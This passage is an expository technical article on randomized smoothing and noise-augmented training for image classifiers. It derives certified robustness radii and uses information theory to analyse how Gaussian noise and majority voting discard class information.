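# Information loss in noise-augmented training and randomized smoothing of classifiers

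## What are noise-augmented training and randomized smoothing?

Noise-augmented training and randomized smoothing both use random noise to make a machine-learning classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. Noise-augmented training adds the noise to the training examples. Randomized smoothing adds it again when the classifier is in use. It runs many noisy copies of one input through the classifier, returns the class with the most votes, and uses the vote to calculate how far the input could move without changing that class. Most of the research concerns images.

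An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier assign it the wrong class. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the discovery to two groups working independently in about 2013, and note that such perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. The best-known remedy, adversarial training, adds attacked inputs to the training set. This makes a classifier harder to fool but gives no guarantee, and stronger attacks have broken many empirical defences of this kind. A certified defence returns a guarantee with its prediction. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, still count randomized smoothing, a certified defence, as a leading approach because it only needs to query the classifier and works with any architecture.

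### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The base classifier f is an ordinary classifier that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one class. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072. The noise ε is a list of the same length, with each entry drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is heavy noise that typically shifts a value by half the distance from black to white.

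Noise-augmented training chooses the parameters of f to make the average loss on noisy inputs small, while the labels y stay as they were:

minimise E[ loss( f(x + ε), y ) ], averaged over training examples (x, y) and over the noise ε.

In practice the training program draws fresh noise each time it presents an image. The outcome is still an ordinary classifier with no guarantee attached. The guarantee belongs to a different object, the smoothed classifier g:

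g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c ).

The probability on the right is the vote share of class c. Geometrically, the base classifier divides the input space into decision regions, one for each class, and g centres a Gaussian cloud on x and returns the class whose region holds the most of the cloud. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) write the same operation, applied to a network's class probabilities, as a convolution with a Gaussian. Image editors blur pictures this way, but here the blur acts on the classifier's output as a function of its input. g(x) can differ from f(x), even on a clean image.

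### The certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. Let p_A be the vote share of the winning class at x and p_B the share of the runner-up. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so that Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with probability p to its left. Then g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

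R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

R is the certified radius. Distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The theorem holds for any f.

The proof considers the worst possible f. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker moves the input by δ, which moves the Gaussian cloud with it. We know only that f assigns a share p_A of the old cloud to class A, so the worst f is the one that assigns A the smallest share of the new cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart, this f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the side the cloud is leaving. A's share after the move is then Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ), which stays above one half exactly while ‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). With more classes, the same argument bounds how fast the runner-up's share can grow, and R is the distance at which the worst-case shares of the two leading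 classes become equal. Salman and colleagues give a shorter proof. They show that Φ⁻¹ of a vote share cannot change faster than 1/σ per unit of distance, so the gap between the Φ⁻¹ values of the two leading classes closes at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing the gap by that rate gives R.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If an attacker moves the input by 0.3, the winning class keeps at least 75% of the vote. At 0.64 the bound falls to 50% and the guarantee ends. A change of length 0.64 could shift each of 100 pixel values by about 16 on the usual 0–255 scale. The noise on a 32-by-32 colour image has a typical length of σ√d, or about 28, which is more than forty times the certified radius.

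Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares has a smoothed version that changes its answer. The vote shares alone therefore cannot certify a larger radius, but a particular smoothed classifier may be much more robust than its certificate indicates. They constructed one that gives the same answer for every input, even though its certified radius at a chosen point can be made arbitrarily small.

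A certificate also does not guarantee that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75. Every input gets a positive certified radius (0.67σ, by the formula), but on ten equally common classes the classifier is right a tenth of the time. The standard score is therefore certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it reduces to clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets right.

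### Estimating the vote, and the cap near 4σ

Users cannot compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing noise many times and counting the predicted classes. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to measure its share. It computes a lower confidence bound on p_A from the count, assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up, and returns R = σ Φ⁻¹(lower bound). With their settings, the chance that a returned radius is too large is at most 0.1%. If the classifier assigns 90,000 of the 100,000 copies to the guessed class at σ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, slightly below the 0.64 it would be if p_A were known to be 0.9.

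When the lower bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. A routine that takes less computation and only predicts, without certifying, abstains when the two leading counts are too close to tell which class is ahead. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with σ = 0.25, this routine abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000. Abstention gives an attacker a small opportunity, because pushing an input almost as far as R can bring the vote near a tie and prevent an answer.

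Finite sampling matters much more at the top of the scale. Suppose every one of n votes goes to the same class. The true share might still be slightly below 1, and the best lower bound is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted failure rate. The largest radius that anyone can certify is therefore σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), however robust the classifier really is. For α = 0.001 this gives:

| Noisy copies n | Largest certifiable radius | The same at σ = 0.5 |
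|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Cohen and colleagues round the cap for 100,000 copies to 4σ, though reaching 4σ exactly would take about 218,000. In their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 drops from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at radius 1.0, which is above the cap of 0.95. Using ten times as many copies raises the cap by only about half a σ. Park and colleagues calculate that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with 100,000 copies each would already take over 1,500 hours on a single graphics processor.

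Raising σ is a much easier way to certify a large radius. To certify a radius of 1 at σ = 0.25, the winning class would need a vote share of 99.997%, which is more than 100,000 votes can establish. The required share falls to 97.7% at σ = 0.5 and 84% at σ = 1, so anyone who wants large radii has reason to use more noise. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) had already observed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* that more noise also causes more classification errors and weakens the winning class's lead, which reduces the radius, so the best σ is not obvious.

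### How the method developed

Noise in training is much older than adversarial examples. Around 1990 several groups reported that a little noise on the inputs helped neural networks on new data. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, explained what such a network learns. When it meets a noisy input, it cannot tell which clean input lay behind it, so it learns an average over the candidates. If the training data cover the whole input space, the effective target is the clean target convolved with the noise distribution, and a sharp step between two classes turns into a gradual slope. (Averaging a small network's response over 2,000 noisy samples per grid point took them about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time, so the sampling bill is an old complaint too.)

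Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, put the effect into a formula. He expanded the network's outputs y_k in powers of the noise and averaged. The terms linear in the noise cancel, because its mean is zero, and for squared error what remains at the minimum is

error with noise ≈ error without noise + (σ²/2) Σ E[ (∂y_k/∂x_i)² ],

where the sum runs over outputs k and input coordinates i. The extra term is a Tikhonov regularizer, a penalty on steep slopes. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) restates the result for modern networks: the paper concludes that training favours functions that are flat around the training points. Bishop's argument holds only for small noise, since it drops the higher powers of σ. It accounts for the benefit of a light sprinkling, and it is no guide to σ = 0.5 on pixels that run from 0 to 1. The convolution result has no such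 limit, and it already hints at a cost, because a blur wide enough to hide an attacker's change can also hide a fine difference between classes.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) moved from using noise as a regularizer to using it to guarantee robustness. Differential privacy adds noise to computations on a database so that altering one record barely changes the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. A bounded change to the pixels then produces a bounded change in the expected class scores, and if the top class leads by more than that bound, no attack of the given size can change the prediction. Li and colleagues replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, an information-theoretic measure of how distinguishable two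 distributions are. No classifier can make two noisy inputs more distinguishable than they already were. They stressed that the protection comes from noise at prediction time; earlier attempts to stop attacks by training on noise alone had failed.

Cohen and colleagues then found the exact bound. For the example above, with σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, Lecuyer and colleagues' formula certifies a radius of about 0.20, Li and colleagues' about 0.52, and Cohen and colleagues' 0.64. All three formulas apply to the same smoothed classifier, so the larger radii come only from better proofs.

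### Why the base classifier trains on noise

The theorem holds for any f, but a classifier trained only on clean images is nearly useless for smoothing. In high dimensions, almost none of the Gaussian's probability mass lies near its centre, so noisy images fall in a part of the input space where clean images almost never occur, and a network trained only on clean images can't be expected to classify them well. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise, certified accuracy was near zero.

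Training on noisy inputs also has a more formal justification. A smoothed classifier does well when P( f(x + ε) = y ) is high for each training example. Cohen and colleagues replaced the hard choice of a class with the network's smooth class probabilities and showed that the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss on noisy inputs is a lower bound on the logarithm of the resulting quantity. Minimising the loss therefore raises P( f(x + ε) = y ), at least approximately. The researchers also varied the training noise while holding the prediction noise at 0.5. Matching the two worked best, and training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much.

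The usual recipe adds noise of level σ both in training and at prediction, and both uses can lower accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of clean accuracy among the drawbacks of noise-augmented training that its method is meant to avoid. The size of the loss depends on the input as well as on σ. Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird with noise of σ = 0.5, in which the bird is easy to make out at 224 by 224 pixels but not at 56 by 56. Averaging each block of four pixels in the larger image halves the noise level, so the larger image holds more evidence about the bird at the same σ.

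Adding noise can lower a classifier's accuracy in four ways. The noise may remove the information that distinguishes the classes, in which case no classifier could do better on a single noisy copy. The information may remain, but the network may not have learned to classify noisy inputs. The votes on individual noisy copies may carry useful evidence that a majority count discards. Or the robustness requirement itself may reduce accuracy, since a classifier that must give one answer throughout a ball around each input cannot follow a class boundary that runs through the ball. These causes have different remedies, but a measured drop in accuracy does not show which one is responsible.

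## How much does one noisy copy of an input still say about its class?

A measure of how much class information the noise removes should depend on the data and the noise, but not on any particular network. Two quantities from information theory, mutual information and the Bayes error, meet this requirement. Mutual information is how much a noisy copy reduces uncertainty about the label, measured in bits. The Bayes error is the share of noisy copies that even the best possible classifier would get wrong.

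### Entropy, mutual information and Bayes error

Let Y be the label and X the clean input of a randomly chosen example. The noisy copy is X_σ = X + σZ, where Z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The entropy of the label measures the uncertainty before anyone looks at the input:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂( 1/p(y) ),

where the sum runs over the classes y and p(y) is how common each class is. Two equally common classes give 1 bit, ten give 3.32 bits and a thousand give 9.97. If one of two classes makes up 90% of the data, the entropy is only 0.47 bits.

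A noisy copy changes these probabilities. Bayes' rule combines how common each class is with how likely it was to produce this particular copy, and the result is a set of posterior probabilities P(y | X_σ). These have an entropy of their own. Its average over all noisy copies is the remaining entropy, H(Y | X_σ), and the class information is the difference:

I(Y; X_σ) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_σ).

This is zero when the copy and the label are independent, and it equals H(Y) when the copy always settles the label.

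The best classifier picks the class with the highest posterior probability, so the Bayes error is

e(σ) = 1 − E[ max over y of P(y | X_σ) ].

Better training or a better architecture could in principle lower a network's error on noisy copies to the minimum, e(σ), but no further. Nobody knows e(σ) for photographs. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, remark that the minimum error is rarely computable directly and that the best bounds on it come from information theory. This is one reason to measure in bits how much a noisy copy reveals about its class.

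### Why class information cannot rise with the noise

The label Y influences the noisy copy X_σ only through the clean input X, so the three form a chain Y → X → X_σ. Researchers who study diffusion models use the same structure. These image generators learn to reverse a process that gradually turns images into Gaussian noise, and *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) treats that process as a noisy channel with the class label at one end.

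The data processing inequality states that no step along such a chain can add information about its start. To prove it, write the information that X and X_σ jointly carry about Y in two ways:

I(Y; X) + I(Y; X_σ | X) = I(Y; X_σ) + I(Y; X | X_σ).

A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The second term on the left is zero, because to someone who knows X the noisy copy adds only noise, which has nothing to do with the label. Therefore

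I(Y; X_σ) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | X_σ) ≤ I(Y; X).

For two noise levels σ < τ, adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation √(τ² − σ²) to X_σ gives a copy with the distribution of X_τ, because the variances add. This makes Y → X_σ → X_τ a Markov chain, so by the data-processing inequality, class information cannot rise as σ grows. The Bayes error cannot fall either, since anyone holding the less noisy copy could add the missing noise and apply the rule for the noisier one. If training on noisy inputs improves a network, the improvement must therefore come from how the network learns.

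Some kinds of noise destroy no information. Calmon, Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels*, give the example of an input that is either 0 or 1, with added noise that is uniform between 0 and 1. A sum below 1 must have come from 0 and a sum above 1 from 1, so the input can be recovered exactly. For inputs that are single numbers, they prove that noise always destroys some information if and only if its distribution overlaps every shifted copy of itself. Gaussian noise meets this condition because it can take any value.

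Gaussian noise also strictly reduces the class information in whole images, provided the clean images carry any. If a noisy copy X_σ had lost none, then I(Y; X | X_σ) = 0, meaning that the clean image X would add nothing about the label Y for someone who has the noisy copy. But with Gaussian noise, any clean image could have produced any noisy copy. All clean images would therefore need identical label probabilities, so they would carry no class information in the first place.

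How fast class information falls as noise increases is harder to bound in general. For a single number between −A and A, Calmon and colleagues' bound implies that noise of level σ leaves at most a fraction 1 − 2Φ(−A/σ) of the class information. A pixel value between 0 and 1 has A = 0.5 around its midpoint, so it keeps at most 95% at σ = 0.25, 68% at σ = 0.5 and 38% at σ = 1. For an entire colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, A becomes half the diagonal of a 3,072-dimensional cube, about 28, and the fraction is indistinguishable from 1 at these noise levels. Calmon and colleagues also prove that with infinitely many coordinates, no general bound improves on the data processing inequality. The loss at a given σ therefore depends on how the difference between the classes is arranged across the input.

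### From bits to errors and back

Fano's inequality turns remaining entropy into a minimum error. For M classes and any classifier with error e on noisy copies,

H(Y | X_σ) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The proof amounts to describing the true label to someone who has the classifier's guess. Whether the guess is right takes at most h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens in a fraction e of cases, picking out one of the M − 1 other classes takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits more. A large remaining entropy therefore forces a large error.

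In the other direction, the Bayes error is at most half the remaining entropy in bits:

e(σ) ≤ ½ H(Y | X_σ).

With two classes, if the less likely one has posterior probability p, the best guess is wrong with probability p and the entropy is h(p) bits. Because h(p) is concave and rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = ½, it is at least 2p over that range. Averaging over noisy copies gives the bound that the error rate of the best guess is at most half the conditional entropy. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) dates Fano's result to 1952 and says there is no agreement on who first found an upper bound, though some credit Kovalevskij in 1965.

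The half-entropy bound is weak when there are many classes, as *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* points out. If a noisy copy carries no information about which of ten equally common classes the input belongs to, the remaining entropy is 3.32 bits and the bound is 166%, but the true Bayes error is 90%. An alternative bound, e(σ) ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(Y | X_σ)), gives exactly 90% here. It is tighter than the half-entropy bound when the remaining entropy is above one bit and looser when it is below.

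Even the best bounds on the Bayes error leave a wide gap, because the same remaining entropy can correspond to quite different errors. Suppose there are ten classes and one bit of entropy remains after seeing a noisy copy. If every copy leaves two classes equally likely and rules out the rest, the Bayes error is 50%. If every copy instead gives one class a probability of 86.5% and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the entropy is still one bit, but the Bayes error is 13.5%.

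### Two classes at +1 and −1

The simplest example has two equally common classes, one at the point +1 and the other at −1 on a line. A clean input carries the full 1 bit of information about its class. The best classifier for a noisy copy uses only the copy's sign, so it errs when the noise pushes the copy past zero. Cohen and colleagues show that for any two-class classifier with a flat boundary, a noisy copy lands on the correct side with probability Φ(distance to the boundary/σ). The distance here is 1, so the Bayes error is Φ(−1/σ).

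The class information has no equally simple formula. A noisy copy at position x gives class +1 the posterior probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x/σ²)), and averaging the entropy of this posterior over x takes a numerical integral. The results, together with the two bounds, are:

| σ | Class information (bits) | Fano's lower bound | Bayes error | Half-entropy bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.913 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 4.4% |
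| 1 | 0.486 | 11.5% | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| 2 | 0.161 | 26.8% | 30.9% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 0.044 | 37.8% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

At σ = 1 the noise has removed more than half of the class information, yet the best classifier is still right 84% of the time. In heavy noise, doubling σ divides the information by about four but divides the advantage over guessing by only about two, from 19 percentage points at σ = 2 to 10 at σ = 4. The same loss can therefore look much larger in bits than in accuracy.

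All these figures are averages over noisy copies. At σ = 1, a copy that lands at 2 gives class +1 a probability of 98%, while one that lands at 0 gives no information about the class. The figures also apply only to a single copy. A vote over many noisy copies of one clean point gets this example right at every σ, because smoothing doesn't change a two-class classifier with a flat boundary. However, voting can lose information in other ways.

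### Information and denoising error

The table gives the loss at four noise levels. A relation that Guo, Shamai and Verdú (2005), in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, discovered gives the rate of loss at every level, for any distribution of inputs with finite variance. It links information to denoising, the task of estimating the clean input from the noisy copy. The best estimate in the squared-error sense is the average of all clean inputs that could lie behind the copy, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Its expected squared error is the minimum mean-square error, or mmse. Let γ = 1/σ², so that a larger γ means less noise. Then

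d I(X; X_σ) / dγ = ½ mmse(X | X_σ).

Slightly reducing the noise in X_σ is equivalent to keeping the current copy and receiving one more, very faint, observation of X. A faint Gaussian observation with signal-to-noise ratio δ provides δ/2 nats of information (one nat is 1.44 bits) per unit of variance in whatever it observes, regardless of the distribution's shape. The average variance left in X after observing X_σ is the minimum mean squared error (mmse), so the extra observation adds δ/2 times the mmse, in nats, to the information about X.

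This concerns information about the whole image, most of which has nothing to do with its class. To isolate the class, split the total:

I(X; X_σ) = I(Y; X_σ) + I(X; X_σ | Y).

The last term is what the copy reveals about the image to someone who already knows the label. Guo and colleagues' relation applies to it as well, with the error of a denoiser that receives the label along with the noisy copy. Subtracting gives

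d I(Y; X_σ) / dγ = ½ [ mmse(X | X_σ) − mmse(X | X_σ, Y) ].

The information a noisy copy carries about the class thus changes with the signal-to-noise ratio, 1/σ², at a rate of half the difference between the denoising error without the label and the error with it. Guo and colleagues prove this for inputs that undergo arbitrary processing before noise is added. With respect to the noise level σ, the rate is −1/σ³ times the same difference.

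In the two-point example, the label determines X, so the error in estimating X is zero when the label is known. Without the label, the best estimate of X from a noisy copy with value x is tanh(x/σ²), which has a mean squared error of 0.45 at σ = 1. At that noise level, information about the label falls at a rate of 0.45 nats, or 0.65 bits, per unit of σ, so raising σ from 1 to 1.1 loses about 0.06 bits.

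In *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) integrate this relation over all noise levels and show that the information between an image and its description is half the area between the two error curves. They also show that the difference between the errors equals the average squared distance between the two denoised images. This distance is never negative, which proves again that class information cannot rise with σ. Since diffusion models are trained denoisers, the formula could also be used to estimate the information loss on real images.

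Class information disappears at the noise levels where knowing the class would help restore the picture. Under light noise, knowing the class hardly helps, because the surrounding pixels are enough to restore an edge or a patch of sky. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025), which includes experiments on CIFAR-10 and 64-by-64 ImageNet, supports this. Most of the information in an image is fine perceptual detail, which erodes within the first few noising steps and is largely the same for different classes. An image can therefore lose most of its information while losing little about its class. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, tracked the remaining label entropy in two trained image generators and found that it changes mostly within a narrow range of noise levels.

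Under very heavy noise the copy is almost useless for denoising. A denoiser that has the label can do little better than return the average image of that class, and a denoiser without it returns the average of all images. The class information is then approximately

I(Y; X_σ) ≈ (1/2σ²) E‖ average image of class Y − average of all images ‖² nats.

For the two-point example at σ = 4, this approximation gives 0.045 bits, compared with the exact value of 0.044. It implies that classes with different average images keep the most information in heavy noise. If two classes have the same average image, the approximation gives zero. This happens, for example, when one class contains a striped texture whose light and dark bands swap places from image to image, and the other contains plain grey. The remaining information then depends on differences in variance and shrinks as 1/σ⁴, so doubling σ divides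 it by sixteen.

### Which features vanish first

Consider two features of the same image. Feature A averages +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, with a Gaussian spread of 0.25 within each class. Feature B is the same thing at a tenth of the size: averages of ±0.05 and a spread of 0.025. On clean data each feature alone gives an error of 2.3%, so a network has no reason to prefer either. Noise adds its variance to the variance within the class, and the error becomes

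Φ( −m / √(s² + σ²) ),

where m is half the separation between the class averages and s is the spread within each class. At σ = 0.25 the error is 7.9% for feature A and 42.1% for feature B. The noise has nearly erased one of two equally good features and left the other usable.

A noisy feature's usefulness depends on the separation between the classes relative to σ, so noise can make a feature much less useful even if it works well on clean data. The formula also shows that noise has little effect on a feature that already varies widely within each class. If s is three times σ, the noise raises the total spread by only 5%.

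Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, proved a version of this rule for data with many groups. They model the data as a mixture of Gaussian clusters arranged in a hierarchy, where brown cats lie close to other cats and cats lie further from everything else. In a thought experiment, they add noise to an image of a brown cat for some time, then run an ideal denoising process for equally long. After a little noise, the result is still a brown cat. Over an intermediate range it is a cat of any colour, and after enough noise it could be anything. The time at which two clusters merge grows with the logarithm of the distance between their centres. Because the signal shrinks exponentially with time in their process, this corresponds to a noise level σ roughly proportional to the distance.

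The information lost to noise therefore depends on the labels as well as the images. The same noise on the same photographs may barely affect a classifier that separates cats from lorries, but leave one that separates cat breeds no better than chance. The theorem assumes well-behaved clusters, and real classes are less tidy, but the order in which class distinctions disappear as noise increases does not depend on fine details of the model.

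### Why a faint difference can survive heavy noise

A noisy copy can still carry information about its class at σ = 0.5 or 1, even though pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The separation to compare with σ is the distance between the classes in the whole input space, and small differences in many pixels add up to a large distance.

One noisy copy of an image can reveal its class almost every time, even when each value in it carries very little information. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose that each value is 0.1 higher in one class than in the other, and that σ = 1. For a single value, the boundary lies 0.05 from each class, so the best classifier has an error of Φ(−0.05), or 48%, and the value carries about 0.002 bits about the class. Averaging all 3,072 values leaves the difference between the classes at 0.1 but divides the noise by √3,072 ≈ 55, which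 reduces it to 0.018. The error falls to Φ(−0.05/0.018) = Φ(−2.77), or 0.28%, and the average carries about 0.99 bits.

In general, a difference of Δ in each of k values gives an error of

Φ( −Δ√k / 2σ ).

The classes are 0.1 × 55 = 5.5 apart, and the noise vector is about 55 long, ten times that distance. But the noise points in a random direction, and only its component along the line between the classes can cause a mistake. That component has standard deviation σ regardless of the number of pixels.

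By the same formula, if the difference of 0.1 occupies only a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, k is 48 and the error at σ = 1 is 36%. If the patch differs by the full range from black to white, the error is 0.03%. Marks that are both small and faint are therefore lost at lower noise levels than marks that are large or have high contrast.

This is also why the hummingbird was easier to make out in the larger photograph. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples k, so σ can double at the same error. Cohen and colleagues average blocks of four pixels to turn any smoothed classifier for small images into one for images twice as wide and high. The new classifier makes the same predictions at twice the noise level and has twice the certified radius. The gain in radius is smaller than it seems, because a given visible change, such as a grey smudge, also doubles in Euclidean length when it covers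 four times as many pixels.

Averaging works in these examples because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and the class difference follows a fixed pattern. Variation that all pixels share does not average out. If the overall brightness of the images also varies within each class, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error for the uniform difference of 0.1 is 40.1% without added noise and 40.2% at σ = 1. Almost all of the errors at σ = 1 therefore come from existing overlap between the classes, but testing a classifier only on the noisy images would make the noise seem responsible.

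## Where is information lost when the classifier votes over many noisy copies?

The Bayes error for a single noisy copy does not limit a smoothed classifier, because its user can draw as many copies as they like. Averaging n copies of one input reduces the noise's standard deviation to σ/√n, so with enough copies the user can recover the clean input to any precision. The user also has the clean input already, since they add the noise themselves. With exact vote shares, the smoothed classifier is a deterministic function of that input, so it isn't obvious why it should lose information.

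Class information can be lost in each noisy copy, in the rule the base classifier learns for such copies, or in the vote, which records only one class per copy. The data processing inequality bounds only what a single copy can reveal. A small example shows the three losses separately.

### An example with two features

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let each input consist of two numbers, again called A and B but with new values. Feature A equals 0.1y, so it is small, but on clean inputs its sign always gives the label and the best possible accuracy is 100%. Feature B is +1 or −1 and agrees with y 80% of the time. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) describes a distinction made in earlier work between robust and non-robust features. Non-robust features also help to predict the class, but an attacker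 can easily make them useless. In this example, B is robust and A is not.

Now add noise with σ = 1. On one noisy copy, the sign of A matches the label with probability Φ(0.1), or 54.0%. The sign of B matches it with probability 0.8 Φ(1) + 0.2 Φ(−1), or 70.5%. The best rule combines the noisy values a and b and answers +1 when

0.2a + ln[ (0.8eᵇ + 0.2e⁻ᵇ) / (0.2eᵇ + 0.8e⁻ᵇ) ] > 0.

This sum is the log-odds of +1. The rule is right on about 70.7% of noisy copies, so a feature that was perfect on clean data now adds 0.2 percentage points.

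With enough data and a flexible enough network, noise-augmented training produces this rule. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, build their theory on that assumption: the base classifier learns the best guess given one noisy copy, and the vote then runs over that guess. (Like Reed and colleagues, they write what the network learns as a convolution with the noise, which is exact when clean inputs are spread evenly.)

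Three base classifiers give these results at σ = 1:

| Base classifier | Right on one noisy copy | Vote right on clean inputs | Certified radius when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of A | 54.0% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Sign of B | 70.5% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Noise-trained (best guess from both) | 70.7% | 80% | 1.0 |

Cohen and colleagues showed that, for a two-class rule with a flat boundary, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary at every σ. The radii for the sign rules follow from this result.

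The noise-trained classifier's vote is right more often than any rule can be on a single noisy copy. Voting cancels the errors made when noise pushes B across zero, but it can't correct the 20% of cases in which B was wrong without noise.

The sign of A is right on only 54% of noisy copies, by far the worst of the three rules, but its vote is always right because 54% is a majority. A smoothed classifier can therefore still use A under noise of σ = 1. The information is lost in the learned rule, because training favours the rule that gets the most individual copies right, which here means following B. The vote only requires the right class to get the most votes on each input.

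### What a majority count discards

The noise-trained rule still gives A a little weight, so the vote shares depend slightly on A. Among clean inputs with B = +1, class +1 gets about 84.2% of the votes when A is +0.1 and 83.4% when A is −0.1. With 100,000 votes, the standard error of a share is about 0.12 percentage points, so a cutoff at 83.8% would separate the two cases almost every time. The majority rule puts the cutoff at 50% and returns +1 for both. Averaging the base classifier's class probabilities would also return +1 for both, since the average probability of class +1 is about two thirds in either case.

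So the vote count contains the label, but taking the majority discards it. Moving the cutoff would be a poor fix because an attacker could then flip the answer by changing B by only 0.017, which is enough to move the share from either value to the cutoff. The majority vote withstands a change of 1.0.

Voting also loses some evidence when the base classifier uses A alone, because a vote records which side of zero the noisy value fell on but not how far. The user needs about 425 copies for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Averaging the noisy values of A and taking the sign once needs about 271, since Φ(0.1√271) is 95%. This loss is modest and hardly matters at 100,000 copies.

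### Why not average the copies first?

If the user averages 271 noisy copies and classifies the average, feature A becomes usable and accuracy rises to at least 95%. But an attacker who moves the input by δ moves all 271 copies by the same δ. The average therefore also moves by δ, while the standard deviation of the noise that should mask this shift falls from 1 to 0.061.

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, proved the general rule. If a classifier bases each answer on k noisy looks at the same input, with noise levels σ₁ to σₖ, the certified radius is

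R = ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ) / ( 2 √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₖ²) ).

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of the two leading classes over repeated sets of k looks. For n looks at the same σ, the formula is the ordinary certificate with σ/√n in place of σ. Averaging 271 copies at σ = 1 is therefore equivalent to smoothing at σ = 0.061, which the user could do directly with one copy per vote. The largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify falls from 3.81 to 0.23.

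The same conclusion follows if sensitivity is measured, as Pensia and colleagues do, by Fisher information, the average squared rate at which the log-probability of an output changes as the input moves. One noisy copy of an input with d coordinates has Fisher information d/σ², and n independent copies have n times as much. They also prove that bounding this sensitivity limits how much information the output can carry about the input. A classifier can't keep using more copies for each answer without becoming more sensitive to the input.

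The theorem of Lyu and colleagues still holds when later looks depend on the results of earlier ones, so a classifier can make better use of a fixed amount of noise. Their classifier takes one noisy look to decide which pixels matter, masks the others, and takes another look at what remains. If the attacker can change each pixel by only a limited amount, masking reduces the total change that can reach the later look, which therefore needs less noise. On test sets that they built from CIFAR-10 and from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, this raised clean accuracy by 1 to 15 percentage points. Masking does not reduce the noise needed against attacks limited by Euclidean distance, because the attacker can put the whole change into unmasked pixels. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same accounting to a denoiser that works in several steps.

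### Could any robust classifier use feature A?

The table suggests a trade-off between accuracy and radius. A gives 100% accuracy with a radius of 0.1, and B gives 80% with a radius of 1. A short argument shows that no other kind of classifier can avoid this trade-off.

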